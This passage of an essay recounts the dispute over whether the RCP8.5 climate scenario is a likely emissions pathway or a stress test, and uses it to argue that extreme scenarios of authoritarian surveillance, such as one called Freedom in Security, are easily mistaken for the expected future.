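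In defence of RCP8.5, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still the best match until the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match for later decades depended on uncertain emissions from land use, and that projections for fossil fuels were much lower. Fifteen years of agreement was also weak evidence, because the pathways differ little at the start. Similarly, a few years of growing surveillance are weak evidence that a country is on the path to totalitarian rule, because a country that will stop at wider surveillance looks much the same at that point.

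One better reply was that warming could cause thawing soils to release more greenhouse gases, so concentrations might end up high even if human emissions don't. Another was that a very strong signal helps modellers distinguish the effects of warming from natural variation in the weather. These are good reasons to run the extreme scenario, but they don't make it the expected future.

Climate researchers have since moved towards the critics' view. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 to be low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate models, consider such emissions implausible, and their highest scenario has lower emissions. It is still a stress test, since it assumes that countries roll back their current climate policies.

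Climate researchers could correct the mistake because they measure emissions and energy prices every year. Researchers on authoritarian rule have much less data, so people could mistake an extreme scenario for the default for longer. Martin guards against this by printing a score of 3 out of 10 beside Freedom in Security and adding that weak forms of it are much more plausible. Anyone who retells the story without both removes the only signs that the scenario is extreme.
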